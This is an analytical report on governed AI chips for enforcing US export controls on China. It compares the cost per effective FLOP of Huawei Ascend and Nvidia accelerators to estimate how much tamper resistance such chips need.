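# What Chinese AI chips cost per unit of useful compute, and how much tamper resistance governed foreign chips need

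## What is a governed chip, and why does the price of Chinese chips matter to it?

A governed chip is an artificial-intelligence (AI) chip with built-in mechanisms that report or restrict where or how its owner uses it. Researchers and lawmakers in the United States have proposed several kinds, mostly to enforce American export controls on China. A buyer in China who wants computing power without the restrictions could tamper with a governed chip to remove them, or could buy unrestricted chips from a Chinese company such as Huawei. The price of Chinese chips therefore helps determine how expensive tampering must be to deter the buyer.

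### AI accelerators and the limits proposed for them

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic in neural networks, chiefly multiplying large tables of numbers. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel, while an ordinary processor handles a varied list of instructions a few at a time. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first used for video games. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer, and the recent generations of its data-centre chips are Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Rubin, from oldest to newest. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and feed it data, and fast links join accelerators into clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example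 of what a leading developer uses for training.

Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations. One FLOP is one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Manufacturers advertise a peak rate, which assumes that every arithmetic unit is always busy. In real work the units spend part of their time waiting for data, and the share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation. Effective FLOP are the operations that contribute to the user's task. Buyers pay for chips to do these operations, so a fair comparison between a Chinese and a foreign chip has to use effective FLOP rather than the peak rate.

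The term "on-chip governance" comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Most proposals since then fall into three groups.

Location reporting would show the manufacturer or a regulator where a chip is. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, servers at known sites send the chip a challenge over the internet, and the chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key that no other chip has. The delay before each reply arrives gives an estimate of the chip's distance from that server, and several estimates together narrow down its position. Network congestion and indirect routes make the result less precise, which matters most near the border of a restricted country. A regulator could use the report only for information or combine it with a lock that stops the chip from running in certain places.

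An operating licence is a digital key, issued by a regulator or the manufacturer, that permits a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip tracks use, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new key. Intel already sells similar licences for commercial reasons through its On Demand scheme, which lets customers unlock functions of a chip they own.

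Limits on workloads would restrict what the chip does rather than whether it runs. One proposal caps the number of accelerators that can exchange data at high speed, either by sealing a fixed group of chips into a pod or by giving each chip an adjustable maximum. This would prevent the training of a very large model from running normally without affecting small jobs. O'Gara and colleagues point out that developers are getting better at training models across separate, loosely connected clusters. That would undermine a cap on cluster size more than it would undermine licences or location reporting.

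Some of these limits give a buyer more reason to tamper than others. A chip that only reports its location computes as well in Shenzhen as anywhere else, and its owner is harmed only if the manufacturer or the authorities act on the report. A chip whose licence has lapsed is worth very little until someone gets it working again.

### Protection against the chip's own owner

A governed chip has to withstand attacks by its owner, who has physical possession of it and as much time as the project allows. Most security features on today's chips protect the owner from outsiders instead. CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial versions of the relevant technology were generally not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

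A tamper-evident design leaves lasting traces of attempted tampering, which an inspector can later find. A tamper-resistant design makes tampering slow, difficult and expensive. A tamper-responding design detects the attempt and reacts, for instance by disabling the chip or deleting its data. More broadly, "tamper resistance" means the cost and difficulty of making a governed chip work without its limits, whichever of these features produces them. A chip that destroys itself adds to that cost because the attacker has to pay for the chips lost in failed attempts.

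The value of tamper evidence depends on who inspects the chip. CNAS suggested it as a feasible early step where occasional physical inspections are possible. Ansari (2026) goes further in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, arguing that it is the right standard for governance hardware in general, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses inspections to verify that states keep their nuclear commitments. The argument is persuasive for a treaty whose parties admit inspectors, but much weaker for a chip in a Chinese data centre that no foreign inspector will visit, because the owner faces no consequences for traces that nobody sees. A chip in that setting has to rely on tamper resistance and tamper response instead.

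### What exists in December 2026

Nvidia and its rivals do not appear to sell any AI chip with limits that a determined owner could not get around. Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness and lists on-chip metering of computation among those that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Making such features trustworthy when the chip's owner is hostile is harder than fitting them on the chip. Ansari cites a design that would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across an H100 and take up less than 1% of its area, and the H100 already has counters that track its own operations. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and Ansari uses that estimate and adds four years for enough of the new chips to spread.

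The closest thing to a governed chip now in use is software. According to Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed that it could show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, firms whose main business is renting out AI computing, would have to adopt it. The tool provides a kind of location reporting, but its use is a condition Nvidia places on certain customers, not a tamper-resistant restriction built into the chip.

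Congress may soon go further. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was necessary, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported the next day, citing people familiar with the matter. At that point, congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text and Congress had not passed it. Passage is likely, because Congress has approved a defence bill every year for half a century, but the exact wording of the chip provisions is not yet settled.

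As worded, the act could take effect without producing a single governed chip. As Infobae describes the bill, a company could comply through facility inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the processor. The signal is the hardest of these to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, also judged it the cheapest. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unfeasible in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

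Even with a signal, the Chip Security Act would only make it possible to locate a diverted chip, not to switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would make advanced processors verify an operating licence before they connect. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that his party will then control both chambers. That improves the bill's chances of a hearing, but its final form is still hard to predict.

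The same defence package is due to include two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland says the block would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues say it would be permanent, and only the published text can show which is correct. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, which could make Chinese chips scarcer and more expensive but would not affect the design of governed chips.

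### Which Nvidia chips China may buy

On paper, approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 and weaker chips. On 15 January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak arithmetic rate multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The United States still bars Blackwell and Rubin chips.

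The January rule is also an example of export control without governed chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume that American customers receive. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese customer must screen its own remote users. Once the chips have arrived, these conditions depend on paperwork and the customer's good faith. A governed chip would handle part of the enforcement in hardware.

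The trade has been small and has now stopped. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped by then, Lau and colleagues report. Some shipped later, and Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Beijing also restricts imports of the H200 to encourage the use of domestic processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report relayed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

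Chinese companies have also rented foreign chips in other countries, but new American controls make that harder. The controls have been in force since 19 November under the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), whose summary lists no change to the January policy on the H200. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, the central provision requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. That equals roughly 750 H100s or H200s at full power, by a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or less than 1% of the chips in the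 100,000-chip clusters that leading developers use for training. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion.

Chinese buyers therefore mostly do not yet face a choice between governed chips and Chinese ones. They would if the US government allowed companies to sell better chips to China on condition that the chips carry limits, or if smugglers brought in governed chips meant for other countries.

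### The cheaper of two routes

Suppose a company in China can obtain governed chips and wants to use them without the limits. It would have to pay for both the chips and the tampering. Some tampering costs, such as skilled labour and ruined chips, recur with every chip. There is also the one-off attack cost, which is the cost of developing a way to tamper and is spread over all the chips the method is used on.

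Instead of tampering with governed chips, the company could buy enough Chinese chips to do the same useful work. The substitution cost is what it would pay to get one foreign chip's worth of useful compute from Chinese chips. If the company cares only about price, it will choose the cheaper option.

Beyond some point, therefore, added tamper resistance stops deterring this company any further. While tampering is cheaper than buying from Huawei, better protection may lead the company to buy from Huawei instead. At the break-even tampering cost, the two routes are equally expensive. Above it, the company already buys from Huawei, so more protection doesn't change its choice. For example, if the break-even cost were $20,000 per chip (an invented figure), a design that cost $25,000 to defeat would have the same effect on this company as one that cost $1 million.

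This matters to engineers because the security requirements in the literature are very demanding. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Much weaker protection might be enough against a buyer who only compares costs, provided that Chinese chips are cheap and available. If they are expensive or scarce, tampering becomes more attractive and the governed chip needs stronger protection. American controls that raise the cost of Chinese chips, such as those in the Match Act, therefore also raise the tamper resistance that a governed chip needs.

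The limits can fail even if a buyer gives up on tampering. A company that buys Huawei chips instead still gets ungoverned compute, and no amount of tamper resistance in foreign chips can prevent that.

The price of Chinese chips may also understate the disadvantage of relying on them, because buyers may have to wait for delivery. After the November controls, demand for Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, exceeded supply. Some companies that had switched their orders to Ascend in the preceding two months faced delivery dates in the second half of 2027, a wait of about a year, according to udn's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese news site. A company that cannot wait that long might pay much more than the difference in chip prices to get a governed chip working without its limits.

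## How is the cost of an effective FLOP worked out?

The cost of an effective FLOP is everything the owner spends on a chip over its working life, divided by the useful operations the chip performs in that time. To find the substitution cost, a buyer has to do this calculation for both the foreign chip and the Chinese one:

> cost per effective FLOP = (chip price + share of server, network and building + lifetime power and upkeep) ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × share of time running × lifetime in seconds)

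### The terms of the formula

The first half of the formula adds up the costs. An accelerator can't work alone, so its owner also pays for the server around it, the links to other chips, and part of a building with cooling and a power supply. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, for example, links 384 Ascend 910C chips and also contains 192 ordinary processors (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*). Power and upkeep include electricity, staff and spare parts.

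The second half counts operations. The peak rate times utilisation gives the rate the chip achieves while it is running. Multiplying that by the share of time it runs accounts for the hours when it is broken, idle or waiting for a failed job to restart.

Suppose a chip costs $20,000, needs another $15,000 of server, network and building, and uses $5,000 of power and upkeep over four years, for a total of $40,000. Its peak rate is 1 PFLOP/s (10^15 operations per second), its utilisation is 40%, and it runs 80% of the time. Four years is about 126 million seconds, so the chip performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 126 million, or about 4 × 10^22 effective FLOP. The cost is therefore about $1 per 10^18 effective FLOP, and a training run that needed 10^25 of them would cost about $10 million.

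Utilisation affects the cost more than the chip's price does. If the maker halved the price of this chip, the total would fall only to $30,000 and the cost per 10^18 FLOP to about $0.75. If utilisation halved, the cost per 10^18 FLOP would double to $2. A chip that is cheaper to buy can therefore cost more to use if its software is poor. Utilisation can also vary greatly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, cites measurements in which changing the software raised the output of the same Nvidia rack almost fivefold.

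The formula leaves out interest and counts an operation in the fourth year the same as one today. Both simplifications understate the cost of chips that arrive late or last long.

### Number formats and sparse ratings

A chip has several peak rates, because AI software can store numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits, formats usually called FP16 (or the similar BF16), FP8 and FP4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second.

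Huawei rates a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs at 31.1 PFLOP/s in FP16, 58.8 in FP8 and 114.1 in FP4. Per chip, that is 0.49, 0.92 and 1.78 PFLOP/s. At a given chip price, an operation therefore costs almost four times as much in FP16 as in FP4, so a cost per FLOP means little unless the number format is stated.

The choice of format also changes how the chip compares with Nvidia's. In FP8, the 950DT has 46% of the H100's peak rate of 1.98 PFLOP/s. But the H100 has no native FP4 arithmetic, so it must run a model prepared for FP4 in FP8 or a longer format, and the 950DT then reaches 90% of the H100's rate. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives an estimate that the Ascend 950PR, the 950DT's sibling, is 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, a weakened Hopper chip made for China, but nobody can verify the figure because Hopper chips don't support FP4 natively.

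Manufacturers also publish dense and sparse ratings. A dense rating counts only the operations the chip performs. A sparse rating adds the operations it would skip if half of the model's numbers were zeros in a fixed pattern. Few models fit that pattern, so the dense rating is safer for comparing prices.

Published figures often mix dense and sparse rates. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* lists Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, at 180 PFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,440 in FP4. Going from 16 bits to 4 should roughly quadruple the rate, to 720. The remaining factor of two comes from sparsity. A buyer who divided the rack's price by 1,440 would underestimate the cost of a dense FP4 operation by half.

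Epoch AI avoids this problem by using dense ratings throughout. It calculates H100-equivalents in FP8, except for the Ascend 910C, which it compares with the H100 in FP16 because the 910C lacks native FP8.

### When extra FLOP/s are useless

Even a dense rating in the right format can mislead, because a chip can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies numbers. Engineers estimate the effect with a "roofline" calculation, which has two limits:

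> achievable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

The number of operations per byte depends on the task. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. It uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. In FP4 a weight occupies half a byte, so the chip does four operations per byte. If it serves 32 users at once, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them, which raises the figure to 128.

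The 950DT's memory supplies 4 terabytes per second. At 128 operations per byte, that supports 512 TFLOP/s (a TFLOP/s is a thousandth of a PFLOP/s), or 29% of the chip's FP4 peak. Doubling the memory bandwidth would therefore double the speed of this task, while adding arithmetic units would not make it any faster.

The table extends the calculation to other tasks and to Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip with 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth and a peak FP4 rate of 13.5 PFLOP/s.

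| Task in FP4 | Operations per byte | 950DT, TFLOP/s | B300, TFLOP/s | B300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for 1 user | 4 | 16 | 32 | 2.0× |
| Writing for 32 users | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | 2.0× |
| Writing for 256 users | 1,024 | 1,780 | 8,192 | 4.6× |
| Reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens | 4,096 | 1,780 | 13,500 | 7.6× |

Reading a prompt (prefill) takes far more arithmetic per byte fetched from memory than writing the answer (decode), because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. One B300 is therefore worth 7.6 Ascend 950DTs for prefill but two for decode. During decode, the 950DT reaches its arithmetic limit at about 110 simultaneous users and the B300 at about 420.

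Real services hit the memory limit more often than the table suggests. The chip also has to read each user's conversation from memory, and it can't share that work among users. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the model. Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token, so an expert's weights serve on average one token in 32. A 950DT would then need about 3,600 simultaneous users to reach its arithmetic limit. Operators can gather that many by spreading one model over many chips and pooling requests, which is one reason for building systems as large as the CloudMatrix.

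Huawei's own measurements on the CloudMatrix fit this pattern. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, in 8-bit integers and got 6,688 tokens per second from each chip in prefill but 1,943 in decode. When they required each new token within 15 milliseconds instead of 50, the system served fewer users at once and decode fell to 538 tokens per second per chip. Memory is probably only part of the cause, since the chips also spend time exchanging data with each other.

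For decode, then, a buyer learns more from the price of bandwidth than from the price of arithmetic. Assuming prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, Epoch AI found that the B300 offered 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has since raised its indicated price for the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, according to Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. At that price, the B300 also offers nearly twice the bandwidth per dollar.

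### What power adds

Electricity is the best-known cost outside the chip. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the system's power draw at 4.1 times that of Nvidia's NVL72 rack. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Shilov) gives 559 kilowatts for Huawei's system and 145 for Nvidia's, a ratio of 3.9. The many reports of "nearly four times" probably come from the SemiAnalysis estimate, so they add little independent evidence.

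The ratio compares two systems of very different size. The CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia rack and does 1.7 times as much dense 16-bit arithmetic. It draws less power per chip but needs more per operation, about 2.3 times as much by Shilov's figures and 2.5 times by those of Patel and colleagues.

Huawei's newer hardware compares worse on power. Huawei says its cabinet of 64 950DTs uses about 100 kilowatts, which works out to four times the NVL72's power per 16-bit operation. The 100 kilowatts may be a maximum rather than typical use, in which case the true gap is smaller. The 950DT has a lower 16-bit peak than the older 910C, partly because Huawei made its logic dies smaller, probably to get more working dies from each wafer.

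A data centre also needs power for cooling. According to MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026), servers use 55–60% of a data centre's power and cooling takes 30–35%, but in new sites built for liquid-cooled Nvidia chips the computing share is heading above 90%. Roche (2024), in slides for the server maker Lenovo, claims an overhead below 10% with liquid cooling. The next table assumes a 20% overhead for all three systems and continuous running at rated power. It also assumes an electricity price of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, which is a round number, not a quoted Chinese tariff.

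| System | Power per chip | Electricity per chip-year | Dense 16-bit peak per chip | Electricity per PFLOP/s per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 1.46 kW | $1,220 | 0.78 PFLOP/s | $1,570 |
| Atlas 950 cabinet (950DT) | 1.56 kW | $1,310 | 0.49 PFLOP/s | $2,700 |
| GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell) | 2.01 kW | $1,690 | 2.50 PFLOP/s | $680 |

Over four years, a 950DT would use about $5,300 of electricity, or 14% of its price. For each PFLOP/s of 16-bit peak, four years of electricity would cost about $8,100 more with 950DTs than with the Blackwell chips. The difference in purchase price per PFLOP/s is much larger. *Huawei-Aktie*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, relays a Bloomberg report that the 950DT now costs about as much as Nvidia's B200, a close relative of the chips in the NVL72. Since the NVL72's chips are five times as fast in 16-bit work, each PFLOP/s costs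 roughly $62,000 more to buy in 950DTs. Electricity widens that gap by about an eighth, or by a quarter if electricity cost twice as much.

Electricity matters more for cheaper chips. A 910C costs about $16,400, and four years of power would add 30% to that.

### Electricity subsidies

Chinese local governments have increased subsidies that cut the power bills of some large data centres by up to half, according to a November 2025 Financial Times report cited in Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). Il Sole 24 Ore names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia among the provinces involved and adds that data centres with foreign chips don't qualify. The subsidies followed complaints from technology companies about the running costs of Chinese chips.

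With the full discount, a 950DT's owner would save about $650 a year, or $2,600 over four years, which is 7% of the chip's price. Half-price electricity would cancel most of the CloudMatrix's disadvantage in power costs against an Nvidia rack running on full-price electricity, since 2.3 times the power would cost only about 1.2 times as much. The 950DT would still cost twice as much to power.

DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Business Times' *Huawei accelerates launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. On the assumptions above, their electricity would cost about $210 million a year, of which the largest discount would save $105 million. At the September price, the chips would cost about $6 billion.

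Aigazine's *China subsidizes AI power costs to boost chip industry* mentions incentives large enough to cover a year of operating costs. The claim is weakly sourced, but even if true, a year of electricity costs only about 4% of the price of a 950DT.

Patel and colleagues argue that silicon, not power, limits how many chips a company can run in China, because the country has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, concludes that cheap energy lets Huawei avoid engineering problems that Nvidia has to solve. In a country with a crowded grid, the same inefficiency would also limit how many chips a company could run, which would cost it far more than the electricity bill.

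### Networks and whole systems

Joining many weak chips takes more networking than joining a few strong ones. The CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back, or 18 for each Ascend chip. Four of its 16 racks hold only switches. Nvidia's rack connects its 72 chips with copper cables, which are cheaper and use less power. At an invented price of $200 per transceiver, the transceivers alone would add $3,600 per Ascend chip, about as much as three years of the chip's electricity.

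Optical parts also fail, which reduces the share of time a system is running. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia announced an optically linked system of 256 H100s in 2022 but never produced it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei has designed its newer system with spare optical paths between cabinets so that it keeps running when a link fails. In the coming quarters, Huawei also plans to ship optical modules that sit closer to the chip.

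Few prices for complete systems are public. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data-centre site in Inner Mongolia costs $13.3 billion for 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $94,000 each. That figure comes from a model of several buildings, not from invoices, and it doesn't separate the cost of the chips from other costs. The estimate also uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the area. If a quarter of the racks are empty, the building's cost per installed chip is about a third higher than if they were all full.

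Chip prices can already include some of these costs. The 950DT's price covers a card with the processor, memory and other components. Huawei and Nvidia sell their chips in lots of eight or more, and the price varies with the size of the order and extras such as networking, according to *Huawei-Aktie*. Adding a full share of the network cost to a price that already includes part of it counts that part twice.

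### Price, production cost and cost to the state

The chip price in the formula is what the buyer pays, which can be far above what the chip costs to make. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained about $500 million of wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, and that TSMC supplied 2.9 million Ascend dies in total. If the $500 million paid for all of those dies, each cost about $170, and the two in a 910C cost about $345, or 2% of the card's current price. Memory, packaging and testing add to the cost of making the card, and dies made in China probably cost more.

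Scarcity explains much of the rest. Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 20–50% in two months without changing the chip. Chinese chipmakers buy much of their HBM on the grey market, typically at several times the price elsewhere, according to Mint. Some of the increase therefore goes to memory suppliers, and some may be extra profit for Huawei. Huawei's accounts don't separate the two.

Subsidies make the cost to the state different from the cost to the buyer. When a province pays half of a data centre's power bill, the buyer's cost falls by $650 per chip-year, but the electricity still costs the same to produce. Similarly, public money for chip factories can hold down the price of a chip without making it cheaper to manufacture.

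Which cost matters depends on who is deciding whether to tamper. A private company compares the prices it would pay after subsidies. Only domestic chips qualify for discounted electricity, so a company that used governed foreign chips would lose that discount, which makes tampering slightly less attractive. A government that wanted compute for itself would count the subsidies as its own spending. In the long run, production cost sets a floor on prices. If memory became plentiful, Huawei could cut its prices far and still profit, and substituting domestic chips for foreign ones would become cheaper for everyone.

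## What do Chinese chips offer on paper, and what do they sell for?

Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million AI accelerators in China in 2025, and Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million. Huawei shipped 812,000 of those, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in Wallstreetcn's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the independent designer Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each. Huawei is also the easiest to compare with Nvidia, because it publishes detailed ratings and news agencies have reported what its chips sell for.

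### Ratings and latest prices

The table gives dense peak rates in PFLOP/s. The Huawei prices date from September 2026, and the dollar figures use that month's exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. The Nvidia ratings are the company's own, and its prices are official or licensed ones, which Chinese buyers often can't get.

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory | Bandwidth | Latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
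| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.78 | none | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | above 110,000 yuan ($16,400) |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.49 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | above 80,000 yuan ($12,000) |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.49 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | above 250,000 yuan ($37,300) |
| Cambricon 690 | above 0.7 | not given | not given | 196 GB | not given | not given |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | none | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | about 150,000 yuan ($21,600 at the time) |
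| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | about $27,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | about $40,000 |

Huawei rates the 950DT at 1 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 2 in FP4 on its website, according to ITHome's *全国首个昇腾 950DT 词元出海算力集群在汕头启用*. Its rating for a 64-chip cabinet works out slightly lower, at 0.92 and 1.78 per chip. In July 2026 Huawei exhibited a 1,024-chip system rated at 1,000 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 2,000 in FP4, which is almost exactly the website's figures per chip. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives 1.03 for FP8 but calls the chip's FP4 rate uncompetitive. These differences of about 10% matter much less than the uncertainty about prices.

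Huawei advertises 256 TB of shared memory for the 1,024-chip system, or 250 GB per chip. No 950DT holds that much, so the total must include memory outside the accelerators. The 950DT also comes in a 96 GB version with the same bandwidth, and Epoch AI assumes that all units shipped in 2026 are this version. It is unclear which version the reported price of 250,000 yuan is for. If it is for the 96 GB version, each gigabyte costs 50% more than the table implies.

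The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT but much slower memory. Sources disagree about what type of memory it is. The Standard's *Huawei's new AI chip find favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* describes it as DDR, the ordinary memory in computers. Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that it resembles LPDDR, a low-power relative common in phones, while Tom's Hardware has described it as HBM. Epoch AI's inference fits the bandwidth best, because the 950PR's 128 GB of memory has only half the bandwidth of the 910C's 128 GB of HBM.

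Huawei also rates the 950PR chip higher than the Atlas 350 card that contains it. It lists the chip at 2 PFLOP/s in FP4 with 128 GB of memory, but the card at 1.56 PFLOP/s, 22% less, with up to 112 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). Huawei may be using chips with some faulty parts switched off, which is a common way to sell imperfect silicon, or running them more slowly to stay within the card's 600 watts.

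The figures for Cambricon's chips are weaker evidence than those for Huawei's. Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* (2026) takes them from an August report by Sealand Securities, a Chinese broker. The broker said the 690 had entered mass production in early 2026, but in September Reuters reported that Cambricon had not formally launched it and that the older 590 was still its flagship. If the figures are right, the 690 can do about 40% more 16-bit operations per second than Huawei's 950DT and has more memory.

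Two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, have raised their prices by percentages similar to Cambricon's, but Reuters' sources gave no amounts in yuan. According to Mint, Iluvatar has doubled this year's shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to 100,000 chips and diverted some that it had set aside for its own use.

### Huawei's price rises

Huawei planned to charge about 50,000 yuan for the standard 950PR and more for a premium version. RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026) put the range at 50,000 to 70,000 yuan in late March. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent then ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips to run DeepSeek's V4 model, and the 950PR's price rose 20% within weeks, according to The Information. Between the start of the year and September, the 950PR's price rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, and the older 910C's rose from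 about 90,000 to more than 110,000.

The 950DT's price rose faster. Reuters reported on 10 September that it had increased by 20–50% in two months, which implies July quotes of roughly 167,000 to 208,000 yuan, depending on the contract. According to the Bloomberg report relayed in *Huawei-Aktie*, the price rose by about 60% in three months, which implies a June price of about 156,000 yuan, or $23,000.

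Huawei's two new chips differ mainly in their memory. The 950DT has the same logic die as the 950PR but costs 170,000 yuan (about $25,000) more. It has an extra 2.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 16 GB of capacity. The premium reflects both the shortage of fast memory and its production cost.

Over a longer period, Chinese compute has become cheaper. When Nvidia introduced the H20 in early 2024, Huawei's Ascend 910B cost 120,000 yuan, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. The 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two, so the price per die has roughly halved even after this year's increases.

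The latest figure for the 950DT, from early December, is $37,500. Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), a reposted article, takes it from a calculation on social media. The figure is an assumption, probably based on the September reports, so it isn't evidence that Huawei's price has held steady. Demand has risen since the American controls of November, and new customers may well be paying more.

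### What Nvidia's chips cost in China

SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, reported on 31 December 2025 that Nvidia was expected to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 for an H200. The personal blog stephenvantran.pages.dev (2026), citing CNBC, gives a price of 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight H200s, about the same per chip, and 1.2 million yuan for the earlier H20 module. The H200 module would cost 25% more than the H20 module and provide more than six times the arithmetic performance. Customers also bore more risk than usual because Nvidia required full payment in advance, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*.

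The United States took a share of these sales by charging a 25% duty on licensed H200s when they entered the country for testing, according to Financial Express. The $27,000 figure predates the January rule that set these terms. If that figure excludes the duty and Nvidia passed the full amount on to buyers, the price would be $33,750.

Nvidia stopped licensed shipments in November, so a company that wants an H200 now has to buy it on the unofficial market. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per chip, including its share of the server. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a much lower price from a university's procurement result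 of 21 October, which lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000.

Blackwell chips cost even more. In the spring, an eight-chip B300 server sold for about $550,000 in the United States and $1 million in China, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. By the end of October, sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan, about $3 million, for a Blackwell server. If that server also holds eight chips, each chip costs about $375,000, ten times as much as a 950DT.

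Unofficial prices show how much some Chinese buyers will pay when they can't buy legally. A governed chip would be sold legally, so its price would probably be closer to the official one, perhaps with a duty like the H200's. For a buyer choosing between a governed B300 and Huawei's chips, $40,000 to $50,000 is a more relevant price than $375,000.

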